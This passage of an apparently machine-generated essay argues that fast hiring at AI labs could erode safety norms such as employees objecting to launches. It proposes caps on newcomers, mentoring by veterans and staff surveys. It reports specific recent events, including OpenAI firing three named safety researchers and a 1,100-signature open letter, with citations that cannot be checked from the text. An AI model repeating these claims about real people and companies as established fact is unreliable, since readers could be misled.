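Coaching could undo much of the interview's benefit. Suppose that half of all candidates would really accept the loss, and that the interview passes 90 percent of them and 40 percent of the others. Then 69 percent of those who pass would really accept the loss. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 80 percent, that figure drops to 53 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

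Anthropic also requires its interviewers to have at least 30 days of tenure and to complete several stages of training on the company's culture and values, according to an Anthropic employee in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*. The training may be useful, but the tenure requirement excludes very few people. In a firm that triples in a year with 10 percent attrition, only about 9 percent of staff have been there for less than 30 days, and two thirds of the people eligible to interview were hired that year.

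Labs can also adjust pay and the pace of hiring. According to OODA Loop, Amodei declined to match Meta's largest offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic slowed its hiring in 2024 to maintain quality. The slowdown gave one group of newcomers time to settle in, but it was temporary, and the company has since grown faster than ever in absolute numbers.

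OpenAI's leaders have been less specific in public. Simo addressed carry-over directly at the all-hands meeting. Schein would consider this more effective than a values statement if Simo's later decisions matched her remarks.

It is hard to tell whether any of this works. Anthropic has better retention than OpenAI, but it was a newer company with a fast-rising valuation, which gives people a strong reason to stay. A proper test would take people who did and didn't go through a given kind of interview or onboarding and compare how they behave a year later. Neither lab seems to have published one.

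### Reasons for less concern

Many newcomers may arrive with stronger safety norms than the veterans expect. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly over concerns about safeguards, and some of the people who later joined from other labs probably had similar motives. If such people make up a large share of a group of new hires, hiring could strengthen the norm of raising concerns.

Employees can also hold executives to the company's values, because executives who abandon the norms that employees care about risk losing staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face lower morale and departures if staff, many of whom joined for its safety mission, come to feel that it isn't living up to its values. The warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects this to happen, since risk sections list almost everything that could go wrong, and this one runs to about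 94 pages. But it fits the study of Silicon Valley start-ups, in which staff left after the employment model changed.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. So many public signatures are evidence against the idea that rapid hiring has silenced people. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic alone probably had around 10,000 employees by then, so the signatories were a small minority even if all of them worked at those two labs. Signing a letter to the government with a thousand others is also easier than objecting to a manager's launch. A count of signatories by joining date would show whether newcomers were as willing to sign as veterans.

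Founders can provide the fixed standard that the small model requires. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, and they hold enough votes to stay in charge. But the standard is only as good as their judgment, and employees who never meet a founder may learn it secondhand from a recently hired manager.

Some habits newcomers bring are improvements. French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", and people from Google and Meta have dealt with services that break at very large scale. They may, for example, roll out a change to a few users first or write up each failure. In March's model of learning, an organization benefits from newcomers who bring knowledge it lacks. A lab that resisted every practice from a large company would also preserve its own bad norms.

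### Explanations that don't involve newcomers

If people at a lab object to launches less often next year than they used to, newcomers are one possible reason, but competition could have the same effect on everyone. An employee in Anthropic's study described constant pressure to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down development on its own. Veterans who believe this could become less willing to delay a launch, even if newcomers haven't influenced them.

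Investors may have a similar influence, particularly now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The founders' votes and the company's legal duty to consider the public benefit should reduce that pressure. But employees own stock too, and a veteran with a large stake loses more from a delayed launch than a newcomer does.

A lab's leaders can also determine both its norms and whom it hires. General research roles fell from 23 percent of OpenAI's job postings in 2021 to 4.4 percent in 2024, according to data from the labor-market company Lightcast published in OODA Loop. If OpenAI's leaders decided to make it more of a product company and hired accordingly, its norms and workforce could change together without the newcomers causing the change in norms.

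According to a critique excerpted alongside *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic has a strong staff culture, but its leaders have repeatedly shifted their positions toward OpenAI's. On this view, the leaders need more watching than the newcomers. The critique is openly hostile, but it's a useful reminder that staff norms can survive while a company's policies change.

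The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI shows how easily an observer could confuse these causes. The company announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, which the three dispute. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

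Whichever account is right, employees now have a reason unrelated to newcomers to say less to outside evaluators. OpenAI both grew rapidly and fired the three researchers in the year to November, so either could help explain a survey that found employees less frank in November than a year earlier.

The timing and location of the decline in frankness could help show whether hiring or the dismissals caused it. If hiring did, frankness should have declined gradually, and mostly in teams with many newcomers. If the dismissals did, it should have dropped across the company in October. The comparison isn't perfect, because newcomers may react more strongly to a dismissal than veterans, who have other memories of how the company treats people who speak up.

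### What a lab could do

The obvious response to a shortage of veterans is to limit the share of newcomers on each team. The newcomer-share formula gives the fastest growth that a limit allows:

maximum growth = (limit − attrition)/(1 − limit)

With 10 percent annual attrition, a team can grow by up to 35 percent a year and still keep newcomers to a third of its members. A lab that doubles in a year at the same attrition rate ends up with 55 percent newcomers, so it can't keep every team below half, but it can decide which teams get the veterans. If the teams that test models and approve launches make up a fifth of the staff, keeping them to one third newcomers raises the share on the other teams only to about 60 percent.

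The evidence for a limit on hiring is indirect. In Weber's experiments, cooperation dropped when managers added people quickly, and the Border Patrol ran short of experienced trainers when about a quarter of its southwest agents were new. Neither result shows what the limit should be, so a lab would have to choose one and see what happens.

A lab could also make better use of its veterans. It could require the people who teach newcomers about launches to have worked there for at least a year, and give them fewer agents to supervise in return. The meta-analyses of newcomer adjustment give this some support. Weber's results suggest that one veteran could also tell a whole class of recruits about a stopped launch, with their future teammates in the room. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even on weak evidence.

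To avoid creating blocs, a lab could check how many people on each team share a former employer. Former Meta staff make up 21 percent of OpenAI, or about two people on the average team of ten, so most teams could keep to a limit of three. The naming experiments suggest that such a limit would make a rival practice less likely to take over, and the study of financial advisers suggests that colleagues pick up one another's conduct. The drawback is that some people may be productive because they have worked together before. A lab might therefore apply the limit only to groups that decide whether a model is safe to release.

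Managers hired from outside need a different approach, since they have the power to impose their habits. They could spend their first few months working alongside a longer-serving manager who keeps the final say on launches. More importantly, senior leaders could publicly thank someone junior whose objection slowed the company down. Schein's account of how leaders shape a culture supports this, though it is based on observation rather than experiments. Bonuses should not depend on shipping dates, since garages' incentives seem to have affected vehicle inspectors.

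To counter habits that recruits bring from earlier jobs, a lab could tell them exactly how its launches differ from those at their last employer. General statements about speaking up won't help someone who thinks their old company also encouraged it. The lab should explain the differences early, since the vehicle inspectors stopped adjusting after a month. It could also favor adaptable applicants, who should suffer less from old habits. But supervisors at the insurance company rated people's adaptability after hiring them, so it's unclear whether an interview could detect it.

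Veterans stay partly because of pay, but the Silicon Valley study suggests that they also leave when the terms they joined under change. A lab could ask about this in exit interviews, but it would need to compare the answers by joining date. It could also ask departing veterans to record what happened when someone delayed a launch, which would be more useful to newcomers than the rule itself.

Labs might protect some informal norms by writing them down. A lab could state which topics employees may discuss with outside evaluators and promise not to punish them for doing so. This would help newcomers most, since they know the least about what is safe to say. But the experience of NoSleep suggests that people may come to treat anything the rule leaves out as forbidden.

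A lab could also use the survey of new hires suggested earlier to check whether any of these measures work, by giving it to everyone and comparing answers by joining date, team and former employers. With 300 people in each group, a difference of more than about 8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Newcomers and veterans across a whole lab, or former Meta staff at OpenAI, could make up groups that large, but a single team or recruits from trading firms could not.

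Publishing the survey results could change the norm, as the poll did in the blue and green experiment. If the survey finds most people still want colleagues to raise concerns, publishing it should encourage those who thought they were alone. If it finds the opposite, the lab may prefer to start with the teams where support is lowest.
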